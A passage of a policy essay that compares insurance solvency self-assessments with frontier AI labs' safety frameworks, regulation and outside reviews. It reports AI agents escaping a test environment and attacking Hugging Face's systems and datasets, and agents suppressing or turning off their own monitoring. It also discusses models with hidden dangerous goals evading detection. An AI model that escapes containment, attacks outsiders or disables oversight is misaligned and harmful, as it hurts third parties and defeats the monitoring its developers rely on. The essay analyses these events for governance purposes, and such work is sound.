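California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its strictest rules for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and report serious safety incidents within 15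 days.

No Californian official has to approve a framework or grade a report. The attorney general can sue a developer that publishes nothing, makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. The risk of being sued for breaking a framework gives labs a reason to promise less in it. A developer could break a promise to "test every model for two weeks" but probably not one to "test models appropriately". Hong Kong's supervisor found the same kind of vagueness in insurers' risk limits.

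New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an AI oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises insurers and reviews their ORSA reports.

The EU's rules come closest to insurance supervision. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. A lab that signs the code gives its safety framework to the European Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each covered model before the model goes on the market. Signatories have to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks;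 and harmful manipulation. The code also calls for independent external evaluation, with exceptions.

The Commission can request more information, run its own evaluation of a model, require a lab to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, so little is known yet about how closely the AI Office will read the reports.

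The federal government has relied on voluntary testing. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give a government institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major models before and after release. The center tests the models directly, so it can find things a lab left out of its report. The agreements don't let the center block a release, although the government has other powers, such as export controls.

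| Rule | What a lab must file or publish | Does an official judge its quality? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public framework, a report with each new frontier model, and summaries of internal risks | No, but the attorney general can sue over false statements and broken promises | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A public framework and incident reports | A new office oversees labs but does not approve models | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
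| EU AI Act and code of practice | A framework and a report on each covered model, sent to the AI Office | Yes, and the Commission can demand changes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Federal testing agreements | No report, only access to models | Officials test the model rather than the report | None |

Ignoring the difference in currency, a lab with annual revenue of 10 billion could be fined up to 300 million in Europe and up to 1 million per violation in California. The Californian maximum is 0.01% of the lab's revenue, so the publicity from a lawsuit there may matter more than the money.

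### The two systems side by side

The table compares the main elements of an ORSA with what AI labs do. Several of the closest matches come from Anthropic's voluntary policy and may not apply to other labs.

| ORSA element | Closest counterpart at AI labs | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy for the assessment | Safety framework | Present |
| Report of the results | Risk Report or system card | Present |
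| Regular schedule | Every three to six months at Anthropic, and with new models elsewhere | Present |
| Minimum list of risks | Four risks in the EU code; otherwise each lab chooses | Partial |
| Firm's own estimate of the capital it needs | Ratings such as "low", with no common unit | Absent |
| Legal minimum that the firm does not set (the SCR) | Each lab writes its own thresholds | Absent |
| Projection over the business plan | Forecasts of capabilities, and goals in Anthropic's Roadmap | Partial |
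| Stress test | Tests of dangerous abilities, and attempts to defeat safeguards | Partial |
| Reverse stress test | Threat models that start from a catastrophe and trace how it could happen | Partial |
| Board responsibility | Anthropic's board usually receives the report after executives approve it | Partial |
| Risk officer's signed attestation | Approval by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Partial |
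| Duty to use the results in decisions | Anthropic must explain why benefits justify the risks | Partial |
| Independent review | External review, compulsory at Anthropic only in some cases | Partial |
| Confidential report to a supervisor | Model reports to the EU AI Office, and summaries of internal risks to California | Partial |
| Supervisor's power to demand better risk management | The Commission's powers under the AI Act | EU only |
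| Supervisor's power to require more capital | None | Absent |

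## How the labs' documents have held up under outside scrutiny

Insurance supervisors such as EIOPA have published general findings about the reports they receive, but no public authority appears to have done the same for AI labs. Most of the outside scrutiny has come from nonprofits, which started with the safety frameworks because anyone can read them.

### Grading the frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, has done the most detailed grading of the labs' frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. Six other companies had made the same promise but had not kept it.

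The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in established high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it handled in an exemplary way. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers gave the 780 initial scores (12 frameworks × 65 criteria), and two others checked them for consistency. SaferAI published the reasons for each score.

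The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, so Anthropic's overall score is

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 ≈ 34%.

| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of the 12 companies | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
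| Best score on every criterion, combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had written on each subject would score 54% (bottom row), three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore can't be due to a lack of known solutions. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries.

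The low scores are less damning than they look, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately used an aspirational standard that other industries took decades to reach. The particular gaps are more informative:

- No company committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk outside its existing categories. Every score on this was between 0% and 10%.
- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity.
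- For the danger that a model escapes human control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards.
- Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail.

Small differences in rank mean little. Meta scored 21%, just ahead of Google DeepMind, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. AI Lab Watch also counted things like safety research, while SaferAI looked only at written commitments. Even within SaferAI's method, the order of these two companies depends on a few judgement calls. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one score from 25% to 50% would add

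25 ÷ 65 ≈ 0.4 points

to a company's total, so two or three such changes could reverse the order. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

It is hard to say whether frameworks are improving. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents, so its later scores aren't comparable. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions made commitments vaguer or weaker without a clear justification. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, left them out. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

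### What a grade can't measure

Grading a company's framework doesn't measure its conduct, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card (also called a system card) after committing in its framework to share test results.

The scores also don't measure whether a commitment is any good. A lab could set a threshold so high that no model would cross it in time and still get credit for having one. It could also raise its score quickly by adding paragraphs on the missing subjects, without changing anything its staff do. Edelman identified this problem in employers' anti-discrimination policies, and a widely used scoring system would reward it.

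The researchers conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies develop their own risk management than to holding them accountable. To learn more, an outsider needs to see the evidence behind the text.

### Reviews with access to internal evidence

METR has had that kind of access at Anthropic several times. Its first review (METR, 2025) covered a pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR received drafts with and without redactions, then asked for further evidence. The two organizations revised their documents several times in response. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk and found the redactions justified on balance.

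There was more disagreement in METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), a later document, lists what METR had seen by then: five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its review of the March version, METR (2026) thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but found weak reasoning in several places. The main dispute was over the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, meaning how likely it was to detect a model with dangerous goals.

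This sounds like a technicality, but it can change the answer several times over. Suppose that there is a 5% chance, before any tests, that a model has dangerous hidden goals, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If they catch 90% of dangerous models, a model that passes has a remaining chance of

(0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%.

If they catch only half, the remaining chance is

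(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 2.6%.

The test result is the same in both cases, but the second model is about five times as likely to be dangerous. A reader of the public report is unlikely to be able to tell which figure is more accurate.

In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and the second version accounted for the planned changes. So at least some of this scrutiny happened while Anthropic could still change the text, but the reviews of the August report appeared months after it.

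All of these reviews depended on Anthropic's cooperation. When the August report came out, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to demand an external review, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz thought it should do so next time. The reviews also start from the company's own argument, so a reviewer who spends weeks checking eight claims may find errors in all of them and still not think of a ninth that the company left out.

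METR has tried a different approach that reduces this problem. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is METR's own assessment of whether AI agents used inside four participating labs, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, might start operating outside their developers' control. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction. Because one organization examined all four labs over the same four weeks, the assessment was closer to an insurance supervisor's thematic review than anything else in the labs' record. But it was a voluntary pilot, and it ended on 16 March, four months before OpenAI lost control of agents in its own tests.

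### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest evidence about the labs' conduct comes from an accident in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a court filing described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's investigation suggested that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents got into five customer datasets.

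OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks.

The attack happened while OpenAI was testing the models, so safeguards that apply only at release could not have stopped it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for models that reached its Critical level. In August, after the attack, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, had reached that level for cybersecurity.

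California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack either. State officials said it fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law requires labs to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a term it limits to dangers that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The agents hurt nobody, and the damage, which involved five datasets, was far below $1 billion.

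The public found out anyway, because OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July and published a report on it in August. But OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret, since the victim already knew. A smaller company might never have noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI could then legally have chosen not to disclose it.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing his stricter bill in 2024. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of that bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and concludes that California must still ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

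### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but a month after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet higher cybersecurity standards throughout development.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports doubts about OpenAI's motive for the request. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, said the new duties could create a "moat" around large labs because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for them. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that start-ups often can't absorb such costs. The request could also improve OpenAI's standing with regulators after an embarrassing summer.

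Kimura thought the protections might still be necessary, and the proposal does address what went wrong. If OpenAI had properly carried out a duty to monitor models during tests, it might have caught the escaped agents before they reached Hugging Face. The existing law might not have applied even after they did.

### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The dispute concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May to meet its legal duties and which is separate from its better-known Preparedness Framework. In the new framework, OpenAI said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated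 California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier in any category, so

3 × 4 = 12

ratings were missing. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its Preparedness Framework, which is where Astra's Critical rating comes from. But the Midas Project points out that this older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that had just materialized at Hugging Face.

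OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. Even if that is right, someone still had to decide the tiers. OpenAI may have decided them without publishing the results, or may not have decided them at all, and readers can't tell which from the system cards.

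The allegation has some force because OpenAI wrote the rule itself. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules and only requires them to follow them. If a firm can't keep track of which of its two frameworks applies to a release, it probably isn't using both to make decisions.

An earlier dispute was about the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February, the Midas Project alleged that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders will find it very hard to prove a violation when a lab both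 writes an unclear rule and interprets it.

### California's lawsuit

No court or official appears to have ruled publicly on the missing tiers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over the attack on Hugging Face, not the missing tiers. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought the case under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53 and weren't written for AI. He seeks a court order to change how OpenAI works, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

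One figure in the case matters a great deal for self-reporting. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to the complaint. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard about at most

27 ÷ 80 ≈ 34%

of them. Some of the others may have been trivial, or OpenAI may have been investigating them still. But it disclosed the higher number to an attorney general who had subpoena powers, and Bonta complains that the company is still withholding details about the full set of incidents.

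OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the lawsuit singles out one company for a challenge that every major lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta's claims are still allegations, but they include some facts that came from OpenAI, including its October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

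Bonta alleges in the lawsuit that OpenAI's safety assurances were misleading because the company didn't follow its own internal policies. A cautious lawyer at another lab could conclude that the lab should promise less and write down fewer of its failures. But if labs mainly learn that hiding 50 incidents is dangerous, they may disclose more.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

OpenAI's disputes are about whether it kept its commitments, while Anthropic's biggest controversy is about one it withdrew. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to pause if the company couldn't make its next models adequately safe. Version 3.0 limited that promise to a few situations.

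Critics say that people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause. Someone may have taken a job there, or argued for lighter regulation, because they believed the company would stop when its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic changed the policy openly, but such people could not undo decisions they had already made. Critics also object to the timing, because a promise to pause means little if the company can rewrite it when it may soon have to pause.

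Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues that the old requirements distorted its safety work. A policy might, for instance, require a certain level of security before the next model, and reaching it might take 50 engineers a year. If those engineers could reduce the danger twice as much by improving how the company monitors its models, the policy would push them towards the less useful project. Staff would also be under pressure to conclude that a model hadn't reached the threshold, because admitting that it had would stop the company's work.

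Karnofsky is defending his own employer, but his argument doesn't depend on who makes it. The disagreement is largely about whether Anthropic would have paused. If it would have, version 3.0 removed a valuable protection. If it would have found a reason not to, the old text gave people false confidence, and they are better off knowing. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done, but it dropped the promise before ever having to honour it, which makes the second possibility more plausible.

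In return, version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic is supposed to be candid about the total danger from its models, even when competitors' models are just as dangerous. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company also said it would "work towards a practice of" seeking outside reviews of these reports, a much weaker phrase than the promise it accompanied. SaferAI's criteria reward both firm commitments and independent checks, so version 3.0 might have lost points for weaker commitments and gained some for outside reviews. SaferAI's 34% score can't show this because it is for version 2.2.

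Anthropic's decision in November to pause the general release of new advanced models shows that a lab can withhold models without a binding promise to do so. But outsiders couldn't have counted on that decision in advance, so it doesn't resolve the critics' main complaint.

### Signs of real use

The four signs for telling a working assessment from a formality can be applied to this record, with uneven results.

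In two cases, a lab's assessment may have changed a decision. After finding that Astra had reached the Critical level, OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. Anthropic paused releases within weeks of announcing that it had met the automated research threshold. In both cases the assessment came first, as it should. But OpenAI's pause also came shortly after the attack on Hugging Face, which would have been a good reason to pause even without a framework. Neither company has published what its managers had planned before the assessment, which is the evidence an outsider would most need.

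The frameworks do poorly on **risks specific to the firm**. Nine of the 12 that SaferAI graded cover two to four familiar categories of risk, and most don't explain why the lab chose those and left out others. You could change the company's name in many passages without making them less accurate. Anthropic's August Risk Report does much better, because it discusses particular internal models and mistakes specific to Anthropic. Few labs publish anything as detailed, so it is unclear how typical the report is.

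**Unfavourable findings.** Labs have admitted problems that outsiders could not easily have discovered. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its bioweapon filters, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents could disable monitoring. OpenAI also gave Astra the highest cybersecurity rating in its Preparedness Framework, although a lower one would probably have caused it less trouble. The best published lab reports are franker about unfavourable findings than most of the insurers' reports that supervisors have described. But they don't give the total number of bad findings from which each lab chose. The public has had a glimpse of such a total only once, when a state investigation revealed that the 27 incidents OpenAI had disclosed were among more than 80.

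**A severe enough scenario.** AI labs rarely make the insurers' mistake of considering only mild events, because they build their frameworks around catastrophes. Meta's, for instance, describes an AI that carries out an entire attack on a well-protected corporate network. But of the frameworks SaferAI graded, only Meta's and xAI's described concrete paths to disaster, and no company published estimates of how likely or severe each path would be. The attack on Hugging Face was much less dramatic than these scenarios, but it still led to a lawsuit that could force OpenAI to change how it develops models. It is not publicly known whether anyone at OpenAI had considered beforehand that agents in a routine test might attack another company, or how likely they thought it was.

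## Which insurance findings apply to AI labs

AI labs now have most of the ORSA's paperwork but lack much of the system around it. Only some of what insurers and supervisors learned depends on that system.

### Why a weak assessment does more damage at a lab

If the coastal insurer's staff choose too mild a storm, the insurer must still hold 120 million, because the capital requirement is set by a formula and doesn't depend on their opinion. A lab that underestimates a danger has no equivalent requirement to fall back on. In the United States, no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, an analysis by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. One small advantage of having no formula is that labs can't copy their answers from one the way many insurers did.

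Insurers also have decades of claims to learn from, while nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes, so the insurance evidence on pandemics and climate change is the most relevant. Labs can partly make up for the missing data by testing, since they can run a model thousands of times and an insurer can't repeat a hurricane. But clean results support only modest claims. If a model behaves well in every one of n independent tests, the highest failure rate that remains plausible (at 95% confidence) is about 3 ÷ n. After 3,000 clean tests, that is

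3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%,

so a million similar uses could still produce 1,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

Insurers need a licence and supervisors can inspect them, yet supervisors found many thin reports. California oversees AI labs less closely. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A lab's assessment may therefore become a formality even more easily than an insurer's.

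Insurers can fail in an orderly way. When Eurovita collapsed, other insurers took over its policies. Regulators can therefore tolerate an occasional failure, and the EU's capital requirement allows each insurer roughly a one-in-200 chance of it per year. Suppose that five labs each had the same yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be

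1 − 0.995^50 ≈ 22%.

No insolvency procedure can reverse a catastrophe, so labs need a much stricter target than insurers do, and verifying that they meet it takes far more evidence. Much of the harm would also fall on people who never dealt with the lab. The misconduct study suggests that the lab's better knowledge of its own costs may not protect those people.

### Few labs, frequent reports

The small number of labs makes review easier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five at the frontier, while American insurers file about 300 ORSA reports a year. If each lab wrote four reports a year and each report kept six reviewers busy for four weeks, the work would come to

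5 × 4 × 6 × 4 = 480 person-weeks,

or about 11 full-time staff. A regulator could read every report closely, which few insurance supervisors can do. But it would have little to compare them with, and it couldn't publish anonymous findings, because readers would soon guess which lab it meant.

Labs also change within months, so an annual report would suit them badly. Anthropic, for example, reversed its verdict on automated research in less than three months. Legislation is even slower to change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that only the state legislature can update the law's definitions, although earlier drafts would have let the attorney general do it. Frequent reporting also gives labs more chances to correct their mistakes. A lab that reports quarterly gets as many chances in two years as most insurers get in eight.

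### Can self-assessment come before a binding standard?

The EU introduced a common capital formula for insurers and the ORSA at the same time. In July 2026, the IAIS advised supervisors in emerging and developing economies on how to start with the ORSA instead. The IAIS's *Thematic note on how to build a risk-based solvency (RBS) regime* (2026) describes how a supervisor can use insurers' own assessments to design capital rules that vary with risk.

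The supervisor first explains the exercise and runs a trial with simplified reports. It then asks for descriptions of risks and governance, and later adds projections and stress tests. It learns from the reports which risks the capital formula should cover and which need the most capital. It can use the insurers' stress tests, if they are severe enough, to set the size of the capital charges, and the capital that insurers consider appropriate to guide the overall level. The IAIS thinks that general powers or "moral suasion" may be enough to begin, so a supervisor need not wait for a new law.

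The IAIS offers Peru's first trial of self-assessment, in 2024, as a case study. Insurers calculated a baseline with a standard model and tested interest rates one and two percentage points above and below it. They could also run a scenario of their choice with their own models, but they used those models mainly for one kind of investment risk. The standard model and templates made the reports easier to compare. However, Peru is weak evidence that self-assessment can come first, because its insurers had an official risk-based model to start from.

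California is trying a similar approach with AI, using labs' disclosures to inform later rules. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people unprotected.

Firms have a reason to skew their answers if regulators will turn those answers into rules, and the problem is worse in a small group. Suppose a regulator sets a standard at the average of the firms' own figures. If one of 300 insurers lowers its figure by 50, the average falls by about 0.17, compared with 10 if one of five labs does the same.

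The other problem is time. The IAIS expects an ORSA regime to take several years to introduce. At the ninefold yearly improvement in Anthropic's example, three years would bring

9³ = 729 times.

While regulators write a detailed standard, an insurer in a developing market may have a simpler capital rule, but an American lab has nothing comparable. So self-assessment can reasonably come first, but labs need some provisional limit in the meantime. That limit could be a regulator's power to stop a release, with a deadline for the regulator to propose a standard.

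### Individual feedback from a qualified reviewer

Some European authorities had given insurers no feedback on their ORSA reports after a year. The IAIS now recommends meeting with senior managers and the board, and sending a formal letter that lists strengths, weaknesses and follow-up actions. A lab's reviewer could write to the lab's board within 30 days and identify the weakest claims in the report. The lab would then have to answer each criticism in its next report.

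Qualified reviewers may be hard to find. The IAIS warns that even insurance supervisors' staff may not fully understand the ORSA, which leads to inconsistent reviews. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a plan for mandatory federal testing that would let a developer release its model if the testers missed their deadline. Under that plan, a slow or understaffed agency would have little effect.

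METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show that outsiders can find weak reasoning if they see enough evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an industry of private auditors with secure access to information that labs don't publish. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. A government team seems the better place to start, because the labs would neither choose nor pay it.

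### A record of decisions the report changed

Outsiders have struggled to tell which of an insurer's decisions its ORSA changed. A lab could show which of its own decisions an assessment changed by recording its plans beforehand, including the intended release date, who will get access and which safeguards will apply. It would give the reviewer a dated copy, then record what it did and why.

Managers could cheat by drafting a reckless plan and then "changing" it to the one they wanted all along. The reviewer can check for this by comparing the original plan with the lab's previous releases and internal schedules. A careful lab might go several reports without changing its plans, so the reviewer should worry only when the findings are bad and the plans stay the same.

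Many labs' safety policies set conditions in advance for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But a post on the blog thezvi criticized version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy for setting no requirement that a model must meet before release. Without such a requirement, a dated record matters more, because it may be the only way to tell whether a worrying result delayed anything.

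### Common scenarios beside the lab's own

The IAIS gives an invented example of two insurers. One insurer's solvency ratio falls from 180% to 90% after a shock to its claims. The other's falls from 145% to 120% after a change in interest rates. The insurer that looked stronger ends up in breach, but a reader still can't tell which is more resilient because they faced different shocks.

Labs' reports have the same limitation. A regulator could ask every lab to work through the same three events, for example a model being stolen, agents escaping from a test, and a large criminal campaign that uses the lab's product. Each lab would also add at least two scenarios that reflect its own systems.

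Some insurers used prescribed scenarios in place of their own, and AI labs could do the same. Requiring labs to submit their own scenarios before the regulator reveals the common ones can reduce this risk, because labs then can't use the official list as a substitute. The regulator should also replace some of its scenarios every year, both to keep up with the technology and to make rehearsed answers less useful. Large insurers' reports on climate change improved after EIOPA asked about it directly, which supports asking labs directly about specific risks.

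### Distance from a shared threshold

Labs have no common figure like insurers' SCR that readers can compare their ratings with. A regulator could publish one reference point for each danger and require every lab to report its distance from both that point and its own threshold. Anthropic would then report 1.97, with a range of uncertainty, instead of "less than a factor of 2".

A common definition may be badly chosen, and labs might copy it as some insurers copied the SCR. They may also train models to do well on the test that defines it. So crossing the threshold should trigger a closer review rather than an automatic penalty, and the lab should have to explain any figure that exactly matches the official one. An agency could update the definitions more easily than a legislature could. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that an agency review, at least yearly, which developers Anthropic's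 suggested rules should cover. The same review could cover the thresholds.

Some dangers cannot yet be sensibly quantified. For these, the lab should describe what observation would change its rating, which at least gives the reviewer something to check later.

### A full version and a public one

Confidentiality makes it less risky for American insurers to admit weaknesses, and the IAIS likewise thinks insurers must be able to share emerging risks and forecasts "without fear of punitive regulatory actions". But a capital requirement protects insurance customers, while people exposed to a lab's models may never have chosen to deal with the lab. Those people have a stronger claim than insurance customers to know what a self-assessment found.

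Each lab should therefore write two versions of its report. The regulator's version would contain all the evidence, including details that could help attackers or competitors. The public version would contain the conclusions, the main reasons for them, the total number of serious incidents and the reviewer's opinion on whether the omitted material would change the conclusions. The public version should include the total because a lab may disclose only a minority of its incidents, as California alleges OpenAI did.

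Labs may object that the full version could leak, since a state agency would be an attractive target for spies. Reviewers could reduce that risk by reading the most sensitive parts on the lab's premises instead of keeping copies. A subtler risk is that labs use the public version as advertising. The regulator could limit this by letting labs omit material from the public version but forbidding conclusions that differ from those in the full version.

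### Penalties larger than the gain

The misconduct study suggests that a firm may break more rules once it learns how little this costs. Suppose that a lab would gain 50 million by skipping a required test and releasing a model a month early, and that it has a 25% chance of being caught. A fine deters it only if the fine exceeds

50 ÷ 0.25 = 200 million.

The lab would pay 0.25 million on average under California's maximum penalty of 1 million per violation, and 75 million under the European maximum, which is 300 million for a lab with revenue of 10 billion.

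To keep large fines from discouraging candour, a regulator can charge much less for a violation that the lab reports itself. The discount can't be too generous, or the lab could skip the test, confess and keep most of the profit. If a lab that confesses must give up the 50 million and pay 5 million more, the fine for hiding the violation has to exceed

(50 + 5) ÷ 0.25 = 220 million

to make confession the cheaper choice. Honest forecasts and newly discovered weaknesses should carry no fine at all.

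### A reverse stress test for a lab

Suppose agents running on a lab's unreleased model escape from a test and disrupt hospitals and payment systems in several countries for a week. The attack on Hugging Face was a much smaller event of this kind.

The table starts with this disaster and lists the assumptions that must have been wrong at an imaginary lab for it to happen. The third column gives the result that should worry managers, and the fourth gives the decision they should commit to before seeing any results.

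| Assumption that failed | Does the lab measure it? | Worrying result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal how capable the model is at cyberattacks | Yes | The model passes nearly every test, so the tests no longer show its limits | Treat the model as highly capable and strengthen safeguards before testing further |
| The test environment contains the agents | Partly, because the lab counts only the escapes it notices | An escape that staff can't fully explain | Stop similar tests until they find the cause |
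| The model will not attack outsiders to complete a task | Partly, because the model may recognize a test | One attempted attack in a realistic trial | End unsupervised use and investigate its training |
| Monitoring catches an escape in time | Yes, in drills | A miss rate above the agreed limit | Run fewer agents and require human approval for outside connections |
| Staff can shut down every agent quickly | No | No timed drill, or a drill that takes too long | Keep the agents offline until a drill succeeds |
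| Victims get a warning early enough to limit the damage | No | No agreed contact with authorities and major service providers | Postpone the riskiest tests until a warning channel works |

The lab has no measurements for the last two assumptions, and it counts missing evidence as a failure. Otherwise it could avoid an unwelcome decision by not running the drill.

A rough calculation can show which measurement matters most. Suppose that 100 escapes happen in a year, and that 4% of them involve agents able and inclined to do serious damage. Suppose also that one in ten of the dangerous escapes that monitoring misses reaches an essential service. If monitoring misses a share m of dangerous escapes, the expected number of disasters per year is

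100 × 0.04 × m × 0.1 = 0.4 × m.

With a miss rate of 10%, the lab should expect one disaster every 25 years. If the lab and its regulator will accept only one in 1,000 years, they can work backwards to the miss rate they need:

m = 0.001 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25%.

To support a claim that strong, the lab would have to catch every escape in about

3 ÷ 0.0025 = 1,200 drills.

If a lab has run only 100 drills, all successful, the miss rate could still plausibly be 3%, which would mean a disaster every 83 years. The lab can then either run many more drills or reduce the number of risky tests.

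These inputs are invented, and a real lab would be very unsure of some of them, especially the 4%. The formula also assumes that monitoring works equally well against the most dangerous agents, so the drills have to include agents that try to turn off the monitoring, as agents at OpenAI had been able to do. Even with poor estimates, the exercise is useful because it makes managers commit to a response before they are under pressure to meet a release date.

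### The Carnegie report and Amodei's outline

The November 2026 proposals for AI are consistent with insurance experience that somebody outside the firm has to check its assessment. Ziosi and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". They want California to improve incident reporting, strengthen the organizations that evaluate models, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. They also treat a framework's level of detail as an important design choice. American insurance regulators have not settled how detailed ORSA reports should be.

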